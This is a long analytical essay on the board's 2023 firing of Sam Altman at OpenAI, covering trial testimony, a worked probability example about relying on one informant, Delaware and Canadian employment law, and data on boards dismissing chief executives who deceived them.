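Altman told Murati that OpenAI's legal department had decided that a new model did not need to go through the DSB. Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*, reported that Murati then checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found that the two men's accounts did not match. She sent the model to the DSB anyway as a precaution. She answered "No" when a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth.

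Peters does not name the model, but it was almost certainly GPT-4 Turbo. A section of Sutskever's memo accuses Altman of lying to Murati about Kwon's opinion of the DSB, and Eddy called this "the Turbo matter" when questioning him. McCauley had agreed in her deposition that a similar claim about GPT-4 Turbo contributed to the firing.

This is the best evidence of manipulation to come out of the trial. Murati heard both men's versions herself and compared them at the time. As general counsel, Kwon knew better than Altman what the lawyers had decided. The subject was important because, if Murati had taken Altman's word, OpenAI might have released the model without the safety review the directors relied on.

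It still doesn't prove that Altman lied. He may have spoken to a different lawyer, or mistaken a cautious answer from Kwon for a yes. Murati called the difference a "misalignment", a softer word than one would expect for an obvious fabrication. As far as the trial coverage shows, Kwon has not publicly given his own version. Altman made the statement to Murati, and nobody has testified that he repeated it to the board.

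Altman rejected the broader charge. During his cross-examination he denied that he had fostered a "toxic culture of lying", according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

### What Sutskever did not check

Sutskever's answers about GPT-4 Turbo damaged the memo's credibility more than anything else he said about it. He had not spoken to Kwon, and he did not know whether the model had gone through the DSB or whether Altman had wanted it to. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said. "But back then, I thought I knew it."

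Murati could have told him, because she had sent the model to the DSB herself. Her testimony supplies information missing from the memo, but it also shows how little Sutskever had asked even Murati, who gave him most of his material.

One section of Sutskever's memo accused Altman of subtle retaliation after Murati gave him critical feedback. Sutskever also did not speak to Diane Yoon, who was named in the memo and had been present at meetings between Altman and Murati. He had named Peter Welinder as a witness to another matter, but as far as Sutskever knew, neither he nor any other director contacted Welinder. The memo suggested that the board talk to two more colleagues, Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, but Sutskever never discussed with the other directors whether anyone had done so.

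Eddy asked why he hadn't spoken to any of the people he named. "It didn't occur to me," Sutskever said.

| Example in the memo | How Sutskever knew about it | Who else could have confirmed it | What Murati's reported testimony added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman misreported the lawyers' view of GPT-4 Turbo | From Murati, with screenshots | Kwon | A first-hand account under oath |
| Altman told Sutskever and Pachocki conflicting things | From his own experience, at least in part | Pachocki | Only general support |
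| Altman left Dario Amodei's demands unanswered | He was involved in the dispute but unsure of the exact demands | Amodei and Brockman | Only general support |
| Altman set Daniela Amodei against Murati | From Murati | Daniela Amodei | Only general support |
| Y Combinator pushed Altman out for similar behavior | From Murati, who was repeating Lightcap | Lightcap and people at Y Combinator | Nothing |

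Directors who feared that Altman would block their inquiry had some reason to keep it small and forgo interviews. Asking half a dozen executives about his honesty would probably have alerted him within hours. McCauley had tried to talk to executives without Altman present, and Altman had demanded to know about any communication between the board and employees.

But Sutskever said he hadn't thought of approaching Kwon or Yoon, not that he had avoided them to preserve secrecy. Kwon could have answered the question about GPT-4 Turbo in a short conversation without hearing about a plan to fire Altman. The independent directors may have made inquiries that Sutskever never heard about, although he recalled no discussion of any.

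The directors heard some of the evidence from its source. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Murati herself told directors about her doubts about Altman, so they could question her and judge how sure she was. They didn't have to rely on Sutskever's understanding of her views, but she could still have been mistaken.

By 2025 Sutskever had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this", he told Eddy, and he called second-hand knowledge "an invitation for further investigation". He was criticizing his method and did not withdraw his accusations. When Eddy asked if he had since learned facts that changed his view of the GPT-4 Turbo episode, he said no.

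### Six reports from one person

A worked example shows why it matters that so much of the evidence came from Murati. Its numbers are invented and are not estimates of how likely it is that she or Altman told the truth.

A hypothetical director thinks there is a 20% chance that a chief executive habitually misleads his staff. She then receives six reports of misleading behavior. Each report was certain to reach her if he has the habit, and still had a 50% chance of reaching her if he doesn't, because people in a busy company misunderstand each other and some misunderstandings look like lies.

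Each report is therefore twice as likely if the habit is real, so each one doubles the odds that it is. If six people report independently, the odds double six times, rising 64-fold from 1:4 to 16:1. The director should now be about 94% sure that the habit is real.

Now suppose that all six reports come through one informant, and that there is a 20% chance that she is unreliable. An unreliable informant here means one who would make all six reports whether or not the chief executive had the habit. She might have a grudge, or she might sincerely read bad faith into everything he does. If the habit is real, the director gets six reports either way. If it isn't, the probability of getting all six is:

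0.8 × (1/2)⁶ + 0.2 × 1 = 0.0125 + 0.2 = 0.2125

The six reports together are then only 1/0.2125, or about 4.7, times as likely if the habit is real as if it is not. That moves the odds from 1 to 4 to about 1.18 to 1, a probability of about 54%, so the director should be only slightly more inclined to believe the accusation than to doubt it.

More reports from the same informant would hardly help. Even a thousand could not raise the probability above about 56%, because the 20% chance that she is unreliable would remain. One report from someone else with independent knowledge and the same one-half chance of a false alarm would raise it from 54% to about 70%, and two would raise it to about 82%. The directors could have learned more from short conversations with Kwon and Lightcap than from another 50 pages of screenshots.

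The real evidence was better than the example in some respects. A screenshot preserves what somebody wrote, so an informant who passes it on can mislead mainly by leaving out the messages around it. Sutskever knew part of the Pachocki episode firsthand. Toner and McCauley had also formed doubts about Altman from their own dealings with him as directors, independently of Murati.

The example may make the accusers' case look too strong. OpenAI was growing very quickly, and several ambitious people were competing for control of research. In those conditions, an honest but disorganized chief executive might prompt this kind of complaint more than half the time. If the chance were 70% for each report, even six independent reports would leave the director only about 68% sure. Disagreement about the memo may come from different views of how much confusion an honest chief executive would cause at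 a company like OpenAI.

Murati's 2026 testimony made her account more credible, since she gave it under oath and knew that opposing lawyers would examine it. But it did not add another source. Sutskever's memo relied on Murati for its account of GPT-4 Turbo, so its agreement with her deposition is not independent confirmation.

### Why both executives backed Altman's return

On the Monday after the firing, Sutskever publicly regretted his "participation in the board's actions" and signed the staff petition demanding Altman's return. He later voted to reinstate Altman. Murati was the first to sign the petition, which more than 750 employees eventually signed. Sutskever and Murati had done the most to build the case against Altman, so their wanting him back within days may mean they had stopped believing it.

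Sutskever's later testimony points to a different explanation. In May 2026 he still described Altman's conduct as "not conducive to any grand goal", according to Reuters. His view of the firing's consequences seems to have changed in November 2023. He had not expected OpenAI's staff to feel strongly about the firing either way, but executives told the board that the company would be destroyed unless Altman came back. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that this would be consistent with OpenAI's mission. He said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which that was true, but that his answer at the time was "definitely" no.

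WIRED reported that he told the court he had put his life into OpenAI and "didn't want it to be destroyed". He also had a financial stake in the company, which he valued at about $7 billion at trial, although he had said in his deposition that he wasn't worried about losing his equity that weekend. Wanting to protect the company, his stake or both did not require him to believe that Altman had been honest after all.

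Murati's position is less clear. Sutskever testified that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time". Murati testified that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors to justify the firing more fully. Both statements could be true, since she may have complained about Altman, and even discussed replacing him, without deciding that he should go.

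Her messages from that weekend, which Field described, support her claim that she wanted Altman back. While the board was looking for another interim chief executive, she texted him that she hoped Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, could "help undo this". She asked Nadella to show support publicly so that OpenAI would not lose researchers to competitors. She has since explained her actions in the same way, testifying that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". In June 2026 she told a Bloomberg conference that the company would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report of the event.

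Toner testified that Murati was "strikingly unsupportive" after the firing and showed no interest in telling her team how much her conversations with the board had contributed to the firing. In Toner's view, Murati held back to see "which way the wind would blow," even though her support could have settled the matter.

The texts partly support this criticism. Murati told Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons and the issues with you". In the messages Field quotes, she does not mention that she had supplied some of those reasons. She was keeping something important from Altman while she tried to help him, though her main complaint about him was that he told different people different things. This is a reason to be a little more cautious about her as a witness, but it has no bearing on what Kwon told her about GPT-4 Turbo.

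Her support for Altman also helps the case against him in one way. An informant with a grudge would hardly have worked through the night to get him his job back, so she is less likely to have invented or exaggerated her complaints out of malice. If the director in the worked example cut the chance that the informant was unreliable from 20% to 5%, the same six reports would make the director about 79% sure instead of 54%. In practice the cut should be smaller, because a person without a grudge can still misread what she sees.

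Neither executive took back the accusations, but they seem to have disagreed about how serious the behavior was. Sutskever thought it called for termination. Murati told the court that her criticism was "completely management related", Peters reported, and that she had been asking Altman to lead with clarity and stop undermining her. Murati supplied most of the evidence that Sutskever presented to the directors as grounds for firing Altman. If she felt the same way in 2023 as she did in court, she wanted Altman to manage better.

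## By what standard should the firing of a chief executive be judged?

Sutskever and Murati disagreed about how serious Altman's behavior was, and more evidence might not have settled the matter, because two people can accept the same facts and judge them by different standards. The same is true of much of the public argument about the firing.

In the first week, people were already judging the firing by different standards. Fortune (2023) looked at who held power, pointing out that OpenAI's investors had no say in its governance and so had little recourse against the directors. Most of the staff judged the directors by their competence and the damage they had done, telling them in a signed letter that they "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI" and had "undermined our mission and company" (Fan and Nguyen, 2025, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*). Jo-Ellen Pozner, who teaches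 management at Santa Clara University, said that the board may have made the right call but undermined its own goals by carrying it out poorly (MacLellan, 2023, *OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps*). These judgments could all be correct, because a board can have the power to dismiss someone and a good reason to do it, and still handle the dismissal badly.

### The legal power to remove an officer

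OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation. Under Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, a board manages the corporation's affairs or directs the people who do, and the board or the bylaws determine how long officers serve.

Under the bylaws that OpenAI adopted in January 2016, officers serve "at the pleasure of the Board", and the board can remove any of them "with or without cause", subject only to the officer's rights under an employment contract. The bylaws appear in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which the organization filed with California's registry of charities.

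OpenAI may have amended these bylaws before 2023, but the rule seems to have stayed in force. A simple majority of the nonprofit's board could fire the chief executive until October 2025, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026), which summarizes an analysis by Musk's expert David Schizer. OpenAI then raised the threshold to two-thirds of the for-profit company's non-employee directors.

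Altman's lawyers would have had a better chance if they had attacked the procedure. The 2016 bylaws require at least 48 hours' notice of a special meeting to every director, and Brockman says he heard about the firing only afterward. Laster (2026) explained in *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas* that Delaware courts have refused for about a century to uphold decisions made at a special meeting that a director did not know about. Laster is a judge on the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears most of the state's big corporate disputes.

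The bylaws also contained a way around the notice rule. OpenAI's directors were its only "members", and a majority of the members could remove a director by signing a paper, without a meeting or notice. Four of the six could therefore have removed Altman and Brockman from the board in writing, then, as the whole remaining board, signed a second paper dismissing Altman as chief executive. As far as the trial coverage shows, nobody has explained whether they did it this way. Altman soon returned, so no court had to decide whether the paperwork was valid.

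The directors did not have to warn Altman that they were thinking of firing him. Delaware's best-known case on this point concerns Eldon Klaassen, who founded the software company Allegro, controlled most of its votes and had no employment contract. In November 2012 the other directors removed him as chief executive at a regular board meeting, without telling him in advance. *Klaassen v. Allegro Development Corporation* (Laster, 2013) records that they wanted to secure the company's bank accounts and software first, and that one of them feared "an irate CEO with access to code". According to Potter Anderson's *Klaassen v. Allegro Dev. Corp*, Delaware's Supreme Court held in 2014 that the directors had broken no notice rule, because directors need no notice of regular meetings.

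### What the business judgment rule protects

Delaware courts test a board's decision twice, first for legal power and then for fairness. The second test decided a 2026 case in which Arthur T. Demoulas challenged his removal from the New England supermarket chain Market Basket. He had run it profitably for nearly two decades but resisted supervision. In 2025 three independent directors suspended him, hired a law firm to investigate, and fired him after the firm reported and mediation failed. By the time of the trial, nobody disputed that they had the legal power to fire him. Demoulas argued that they had acted in bad faith to please his sisters, who together held most of the shares.

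He lost because Laster applied the business judgment rule, under which courts presume that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the corporation. Unless a challenger disproves one of these, the judge checks only that the decision was rational. Laster quoted an earlier ruling that called this "something as close to non-review as our law contemplates."

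The rule's requirement that directors inform themselves matters most for OpenAI, since Sutskever had checked so little of his memo, but it is a weak requirement. Demoulas complained that the directors had acted on rumors of a planned employee walkout, and that one source was his nephew, the son of the sister most hostile to him. Laster answered that the rules of evidence do not apply in business, and that how much information to gather before acting is itself a business judgment. A court would probably have forgiven OpenAI's directors for relying on screenshots, especially as they had also dealt with Altman themselves and heard from Murati directly.

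The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI's directors could show much less of a process than Market Basket's. The rumors at Market Basket led to a suspension with pay, and the directors fired Demoulas only after investigators had interviewed 24 current and former employees. A patient, documented process like this greatly strengthens a board's claim to have acted in good faith, according to Goodwin's *There's Only One Boss* (2026), a law firm's summary of the ruling.

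Altman could also have attacked the directors' motives. Directors act in bad faith if they pursue anything other than the corporation's interests, and Laster lists envy and revenge among the bad motives. Altman had sought to remove D'Angelo and Toner from the board, and Sutskever believed Altman had undermined him. But Altman would have had to prove that the directors had voted out of such grievances rather than concern for OpenAI.

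Courts developed the business judgment rule largely in disputes about companies with shareholders, so it needs some adapting for a nonprofit. The Delaware Code extends its basic provisions on boards to corporations without stock, unless their certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. A nonprofit's directors must honestly believe that a decision serves its charitable purpose, rather than the interests of shareholders. Fewer people can enforce that duty. Shareholders can sue a company's directors, but OpenAI's only members were the directors themselves. The state attorneys general who supervise charities could have intervened, but the staff and investors had no obvious legal claim against the board.

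So the OpenAI board would probably have passed this test too, but that would be little evidence that its decision was wise. Laster could rule for the Market Basket directors even though, as he wrote, "we will never know if another path might have been better".

### What "cause" means in a contract

A board doesn't need to find serious misconduct before it can fire a chief executive, though many people assumed it did. They were thinking of "cause," which usually affects what a fired executive is owed. An executive's contract usually defines cause as a serious crime, fraud, deliberate misconduct that harms the company, refusal to follow the board's lawful instructions, or a major breach of the contract. Many contracts also require the board to describe the problem in writing and give the executive some weeks to fix it, if it can be fixed.

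These clauses mostly determine what the executive takes with him, such as severance pay and shares he has not yet fully earned, rather than whether he can keep the job. Market Basket's directors removed Demoulas "without cause", although Laster thought his behavior after the suspension had given them "ample cause".

If Altman knowingly told the board that two unapproved GPT-4 enhancements had passed their safety review, that would probably count as cause under a typical contract, though forgetting to mention ChatGPT probably would not. But Altman says he had no equity in OpenAI, so a finding of cause would probably have cost him less money than it would most chief executives.

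### When dishonesty justifies dismissal

Employment law is a better place to look for a standard of fairness, because judges in some countries ask whether an employee deserved to be fired. In one leading case, the Canadian telephone company BC Tel dismissed an employee named McKinley, who had high blood pressure and had asked for a less stressful job while on medical leave. Padda and Brandt explain in *Essentials* that when he sued, the company argued that it had just cause because he had been dishonest about his condition and how it could be treated.

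The Supreme Court of Canada sided with McKinley in 2001 and rejected the idea that any dishonesty justifies dismissal. The court's test is "whether the employee's dishonesty gave rise to a breakdown in the employment relationship" (quoted in Alexi's *What are the principles applicable to the dismissal of a dishonest employee*). According to Canadian HR Reporter's *Theory that any dishonest conduct is grounds for dismissal no longer holds*, dishonesty can cause such a breakdown by violating an essential condition of the contract, destroying the trust that the work requires, or being fundamentally at odds with the employee's duties to the employer.

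Judges apply the test in two steps. They first decide whether the employer has proved that the employee was more likely than not dishonest. Then they decide whether the dishonesty was serious enough, in context, to justify dismissal. EKB's *Employers Beware* describes a case in which a business called Oak Bay fired an employee, Ms. Stock, over the way she had marked reservations. She said she had not been getting proper credit for her bookings. The court found that she had been dishonest but that this did not justify firing her.

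Courts are less lenient with senior managers. British Columbia's Court of Appeal upheld the dismissal of a car dealer's president of operations, who earned at least $750,000 a year, for claiming two meals with his wife as business expenses. The meals cost about $250, according to McMillan's *BC Court of Appeal Confirms Dishonesty Constitutes Cause for Dismissal*. The sum was trivial for someone on his salary, but his employer had to be able to trust someone in his position.

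Hiding misconduct makes it worse. The same court ordered a new trial in the case of a ferry company employee named Roe, who had used out-of-date vouchers that nobody could trace to him. JD Supra reported that the trial judge had called the matter insignificant without considering the evidence that Roe had concealed it.

*McKinley* fits well with progressive discipline, the common practice of moving from a spoken warning to a written one, then suspension, then dismissal. At each step before dismissal, the employee learns what he has to change and gets a chance to change it. Employers can skip steps when the misconduct is grave. According to Mondaq, a milder sanction may be more appropriate for less serious dishonesty, and courts may consider the employee's record, his length of service and whether he planned what he did.

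None of this bound OpenAI. Employers in California can generally dismiss people without giving a reason. Even in Canada, *McKinley* only determines whether an employer can dismiss someone without notice or pay, and an employer that fails the test can still dismiss the person by paying. Altman's defenders can use the case as a guide to what a fair employer would want to know before calling someone dishonest and firing him for it, but not to show that he was entitled to keep his job.

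Used that way, *McKinley* helps each side on a different point. The board said it had lost confidence in Altman, which resembles the breakdown that the Canadian judges had in mind, and the case of the two meals suggests that even small deceptions can be enough at the top of a company. But while the business judgment rule gives great weight to the directors' honest belief, a Canadian judge applying *McKinley* would decide from the evidence whether the employee was dishonest and whether the trust could have survived. It would be hard to prove that Altman was dishonest where he is accused of keeping silent.

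### The duty to the mission

OpenAI's directors also had a duty to the nonprofit's mission, which most boards don't have. The founding certificate in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* commits the nonprofit to technology that benefits the public and rules out running the organization for anyone's private gain. Investors knew about this duty, which takes "precedence over any obligation to generate a profit", according to a notice at the top of OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), the founding contract of one of the companies in the group.

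In October 2025, OpenAI and California's attorney general agreed that the nonprofit's board owes its duties to the nonprofit, the mission and the public (California Attorney General, *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG*, 2025). The agreement came two years after the firing, but it bases those duties on Delaware law, which also governed the directors in 2023.

Losses to Microsoft or to employees with shares therefore could not be decisive in themselves. Some of the board's defenders go further and say that OpenAI's survival was not decisive either. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes Brockman himself as once saying that "the true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI" but for AGI to go well for humanity. Toner's remark that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission relies on the same distinction.

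But directors who share the mission can still disagree about whom to employ. A director who thinks safe AI depends on accurate reports to the board has a strong reason to replace a chief executive she can't believe. Another director has an equally strong reason to keep him if she expects the staff to follow him to Microsoft and continue the same work there, beyond the control of any charity's board. Pozner made a similar point to MacLellan, saying that the firing might have put the mission at risk by giving up control over the direction of AI.

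Musk's lawyers tried to draw a clearer rule from OpenAI's mission, arguing in *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies* (2026) that courts commonly remove officers and directors who fail to carry out a charity's public purpose. This is one side's argument, and it applies to officers who have failed the mission itself. A chief executive who keeps the board uninformed may end up failing the mission, but could also be serving it well.

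### Why a chief executive is not an ordinary employee

A warning works on a reservations clerk because her supervisor can check her bookings the following week. OpenAI's directors got most of their information from Altman, so unless they found other sources, they could not have known whether a warning had worked.

Delaware law protects directors who rely "in good faith" on what officers report to them, and OpenAI's bylaws do the same. Directors who have stopped believing the chief executive can hardly claim good faith if they keep relying on his reports. They have to act, but finding other ways to check what he tells them could be enough.

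A chief executive also has more power to fight back. When an earlier board fired Demoulas in 2014, employees walked out and customers boycotted the stores for weeks. The company nearly went bankrupt, and he returned to run it. A formal warning gives a chief executive with that much power time to prepare. OpenAI's directors had reason to worry about this because Altman had tried to change the board's membership.

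Altman also needs less protection. The *McKinley* judges were concerned about people who depend on work for much of their livelihood and self-respect and have little bargaining power. Altman had a new job at Microsoft within three days of being fired.

These are good reasons not to apply the rules for clerks to chief executives, but they do not show that a board can ignore proportion. It is unfair to publicly accuse a man of lacking candor without giving him a chance to answer, however rich he is, and the accusation can hurt his reputation for years. A mistake also does more harm at the top of a company than at the bottom. If Oak Bay was wrong about its employee, she lost a job, whereas an error about Altman by OpenAI's board would also harm hundreds of employees and a great many customers.

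Losing trust in a chief executive does not by itself justify a firing, because directors can lose trust for bad reasons, such as a rival's gossip or a quarrel over a research paper. If distrust were enough, even a firing for those reasons would be justified. Directors need reasonable grounds for their distrust, and the more damage a removal will do, the more carefully they should check those grounds.

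A board can also warn a chief executive. Laster found that Klaassen's directors had spent years coaching him, partly because he kept telling them to expect good quarters that turned out badly. In 2010 two directors won him more time when the investors' representatives were ready to consider replacing him. In July 2012 one of those two directors told him that one more vote would remove him, and in September both warned him that his job was in danger. The directors kept the final vote secret, but Klaassen had known for months that they might remove him.

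### A four-part test

A fair standard for the OpenAI case has to take account of a chief executive's power and also of the harm that a mistaken firing can do. Courts in Canada and Europe face a similar problem when a government restricts someone's rights for the public good, and they use a test of proportionality with roughly four parts. Adapted to a board, it runs as follows:

1. The directors have a proper aim, such as getting the information they need to supervise the company. Revenge and keeping their own seats are not proper aims.
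2. Removing the chief executive would actually serve that aim.
3. No milder measure would serve it as well.
4. The benefits of removal outweigh the harm, including the harm if the directors are mistaken.

Delaware courts have a stricter standard close to this, called enhanced scrutiny. Judges examine whether the directors' aim was reasonable and "the fit between the means and the end", as Laster put it. They use this standard when directors intrude on shareholders' rights, for example by interfering with a vote, and Laster did not apply it to the firing of Demoulas. The four-part test is therefore a way to judge whether the directors decided well, but it would not have given Altman a case in court.

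Directors can be judged only on what they knew or could have found out at the time, so the staff revolt counts against them only to the extent that they should have foreseen it. The fourth part should compare the firing with the best milder measure, because almost any firing looks good next to doing nothing. A reprimand that achieved nine-tenths as much as the firing, with a tenth of the harm, would usually be the better choice.

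### An example: one undisclosed investment

Suppose a chief executive owns part of a small firm that sells software to his company, and he has never told the board. The directors find out from a newspaper. They want to prevent deals that benefit him at the company's expense. That is a proper aim, and firing him would serve it.

Removal fails the third part of the standard. The directors can make him sell his stake, keep him out of any dealings with the supplier and have an auditor check his other investments every year. Ownership leaves records that others can inspect, so these measures would protect the company about as well as replacing him would.

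Now suppose the directors had asked him twice in writing about outside interests, and he had answered both times that he had none. The auditor could still check his investments, but the directors also depend on his word for things no auditor can easily check, such as whether a product is ready for release. Their aim is now to have a chief executive they can believe, and it is much less clear that anything milder than removal would achieve that.

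Some invented numbers illustrate the fourth part. The directors think there is a 70% chance that the chief executive deceived them deliberately and a 30% chance that he misunderstood the question. Keeping him will eventually cost the company $50 million if he deceived them and nothing if he didn't. Replacing him will cost $30 million in disruption either way.

Firing him today saves an average of $35 million (70% of $50 million) and costs $30 million, so the company comes out $5 million ahead. But an investigation that established the truth for $2 million would allow the directors to fire him only if he had deceived them. In millions of dollars, the average gain would then be:

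0.7 × (50 − 30) − 2 = 12

The directors should investigate first, although firing him today would be better than doing nothing. Investigating spares the company a needless $30 million disruption in the 30% of cases in which he is innocent, which saves $9 million on average. It is therefore worthwhile as long as its total cost is less than $9 million.

An investigation can cost more than the lawyers' fees, because the chief executive might delete messages, rally the staff or persuade a wavering director to change sides while it is under way. If the directors reasonably expected such actions to cost more than $7 million on top of the $2 million in fees, they would be right to fire him at once. Much of the argument about the OpenAI board's haste is over how large this danger was and how sure the directors already were.

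### "Allowed to" and "had to"

OpenAI's board was almost certainly allowed to fire Altman. Its bylaws gave it the power, though there may have been flaws in the procedure, and Delaware's courts would have been reluctant to second-guess the decision. It is far harder to show that the directors were required to fire him, which would be true only if any milder measure would have breached their duty to the mission. The later finding that his conduct "did not mandate removal" contradicts only this stronger claim.

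A board may fire a chief executive without being obliged to, and directors who weigh the risks differently can reasonably reach opposite decisions. The dispute over Altman's firing is therefore about whether the directors chose well. Their legal power to fire him does not settle that question, and neither does the argument that his conduct did not require removal.

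## Is misleading the board a usual ground for firing a chief executive?

Boards often fire chief executives who have deceived them, but they also keep many. When they fire one, they can usually name a specific deception that the executive has admitted or an investigation has confirmed. OpenAI's directors instead cited a pattern of behavior.

Other boards' decisions contradict the popular claims that any normal board would have fired Altman and that no normal board fires anyone over candor alone. But those decisions cannot prove that a firing was fair, because directors can be too lenient with a founder who has made them rich, or too harsh when newspapers are watching.

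### Why deceiving the board is serious

Directors depend heavily on what the chief executive tells them, so after one deception they cannot tell which of his other reports are true. On this view, the subject of the lie hardly matters, because the directors can no longer effectively oversee any part of the company.

Delaware's courts take such deceit seriously, even when it consists of silence. In 1988 the publisher Macmillan was for sale, and its chief executive, Edward Evans, favored the investment firm KKR. He secretly told KKR what the rival bidder, Robert Maxwell, had offered. When an adviser later assured Macmillan's directors that the auction had been fair, Evans was present but said nothing. In *Mills Acquisition v. Macmillan* (1989), the Delaware Supreme Court called this "a fraud upon the board" and blocked the agreement with KKR. In *Gantler v. Stephens* (2009), the same court confirmed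 that officers owe a corporation the same duties of care and loyalty as directors.

An officer is also the corporation's agent. Agents generally have to make a reasonable effort to pass on what the people they work for would want to know, so an officer can fail in this duty without telling a lie.

The duty has limits, however. Evans hid his own actions, knowing they bore directly on the directors' decision. Altman's silence about ChatGPT was different, because the directors apparently had no vote to take and he may not have realized that the release would matter to them. If Altman knew that his alleged claim about three safety approvals was false, it would be closer to what Evans did. Even then, the Macmillan ruling would not show that the directors should fire him, because the court stopped a deal and did not decide what a board should do with a chief executive who deceives it.

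The argument for dismissal also goes too far when it treats every lie alike. Many people who would lie about an affair would never lie about a safety test. A director who catches a chief executive hiding an affair learns something about his honesty, but less than if he had misreported a test. This distinction helps OpenAI's directors, because most of the chief executives whom other boards have fired for concealment were hiding their private lives, whereas Altman's accusers say he misled the board about the company and the board itself.

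Directors who distrust the chief executive can get their information from other people only if he lets them. According to a *Wall Street Journal* article on the firing, as relayed in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *OpenAI #12*, Altman responded to Murati's criticism of his management by bringing the head of human resources to their private meetings until Murati said she would not share her feedback with the board. This account is second-hand, and Altman may have had a better reason for wanting a third person in the room. If it is accurate, he was closing off one of the directors' few other sources of information, which would damage oversight more than most of the individual false statements.

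### How often dishonesty costs chief executives their jobs

The share of misbehaving chief executives whose boards dismiss them shows whether firing is a usual response to misconduct. It is easy to confuse with the share of departing chief executives who leave because of misconduct, which is small, but it is much larger.

The best evidence comes from *Scoundrels in the C-Suite*, by the Stanford researchers Larcker and Tayan. They searched the news from 2000 to 2015 for chief executives whose behavior was questionable but not clearly illegal, and found 38 incidents that had each attracted more than ten news reports. In 13 of them (34%), the chief executive had lied to the board or shareholders about a personal matter such as a criminal record or a degree. Of all 38 incidents, 22 (58%) ended in dismissal, counting resignations that coincided with the first reports or followed public pressure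 on the board.

The study gives no separate dismissal rate for lying, but it reports that boards fired some chief executives who lied and kept others, even when the lie was as plain as a false line on a résumé. Only questionable use of company money, which accounted for six cases, almost always led to dismissal. If five of those six chief executives lost their jobs, boards dismissed 17 of the other 32, or about half. Half is a reasonable guess for lying too, but 13 cases of lying are too few to be confident about it.

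The sample also leaves out cases that boards handled in private. A chief executive who misled his directors but kept his job after a warning would not have made the news, so the true dismissal rate may be lower. But boards also dismiss people quietly. The medical company Stryker said that its chief executive was leaving "for family reasons", and 20 days later the press reported his affair with a former employee.

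In about a third of the incidents, the board took some step other than dismissal, such as removing the chief executive as chairman or director or cutting his bonus. OpenAI's directors therefore had precedents for milder sanctions. They also had precedents for acting without an outside inquiry, since Larcker and Tayan could find an independent review in only 55% of the cases. But a board has little need for an inquiry when the facts are already public, as when a chief executive publicly insults customers or a newspaper reports that he doesn't have the degree he claimed.

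The Stanford study offers some support for the OpenAI directors' worry that Altman would keep misleading them. About a fifth of the chief executives it covered had other questionable behavior on record, before or after the incident. Another study, which Fortune (2015) reported, examined 219 indiscretions by chief executives, a third of which involved dishonesty. Cline, one of its researchers, said that chief executives whose indiscretions did significant harm were often repeat offenders. Neither finding shows that a second offense is likely in any particular case.

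Chief executives rarely leave over misconduct, which may be why OpenAI's announcement startled people. According to exechange's *CEO ousters hit near-record high in 2025* (2025), 2,705 chief executives left companies in the Russell 3000, an index of the largest American public companies, between 2017 and 2025. Of these, 44, or 1.6%, left amid allegations of misconduct. exechange judges that about a third of the 2,705 were forced out, so misconduct accounts for about 5% of forced exits. It has no category for lying to the board. Four of the 44 cases involved a breach of fiduciary duty, which could include lying to the board, and in 14 the company cited its standards without saying how the chief executive had violated them.

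An older study gives a far higher share. PwC's *CEO turnover at record high; successors following long serving CEOs struggling* (2019) found that ethical lapses caused 39% of forced departures at the world's 2,500 largest public companies in 2018, up from 26% the year before. Daily Herald's *More CEOs were forced out for ethical lapses in 2018* (2019) counts 89 forced departures that year, so the 39% represents about 35 people. Part of the gap arises because PwC also counts chief executives who lost their jobs over something their employees did, such as paying bribes. The year was also unusual, as boards were responding to the MeToo movement and exechange recorded more misconduct cases in 2018 than in any other year it covered.

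In the latest count, Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed employees find new jobs, attributed 17 chief executives' exits in the first nine months of 2026 to allegations of professional misconduct, compared with 5 in all of 2025 and 8 in 2024 (Ewen, 2026, *CEO exits due to misconduct have doubled compared to 2024*). Boards may be getting stricter, but with numbers this small, the rise could also come from companies being more open about why people leave.

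Boards part with chief executives over poor working relationships more often than over ethical concerns. For its *2025 Public Company Board Practices Oversight Survey* (2025), NACD, an association of corporate directors, asked 150 respondents why their company had last changed its chief executive. Respondents could give more than one reason. Ten percent cited a breakdown in the relationship between the board and the chief executive, and about 3% cited ethical concerns.

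The OpenAI firing could have gone under either heading. Lightcap put it under the first in his memo, while the directors came much closer to the second in their statement. The directors could have said less. About 31% of the announcements that exechange studied gave no reason for the departure, and companies rarely dismiss anyone formally for cause, because cause is hard to prove and alleging it invites a lawsuit. The directors chose one of the more damaging explanations available when they publicly accused Altman of a lack of candor.

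Boards may also punish misconduct that is easy to prove more readily than misconduct that does more harm. Researchers at the University of Denver examined nearly 400 scandals and found that chief executives lost their jobs faster over personal scandals than over financial fraud. An affair is quicker to prove than fraud, though few people would call it worse.

### Five chief executives who hid something

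The four best-known comparisons are BP, Nestlé, Kohl's and Hewlett-Packard. Nvidia joined them in November 2026.

| Company and chief executive | What he concealed | Who investigated | Did he get a hearing first? | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hewlett-Packard, Mark Hurd (2010) | A close personal relationship with a contractor | Outside lawyers working for the board | Yes | Forced resignation, with about $12 million in severance |
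| BP, Bernard Looney (2023) | Past relationships with colleagues | The board, with outside lawyers | Yes, in 2022 and 2023 | Resignation, then dismissal without notice and the loss of up to £32.4 million |
| Kohl's, Ashley Buchanan (2025) | A personal relationship with a supplier's founder | Outside lawyers, under the board's audit committee | Not publicly known | Dismissal for cause and loss of his share awards |
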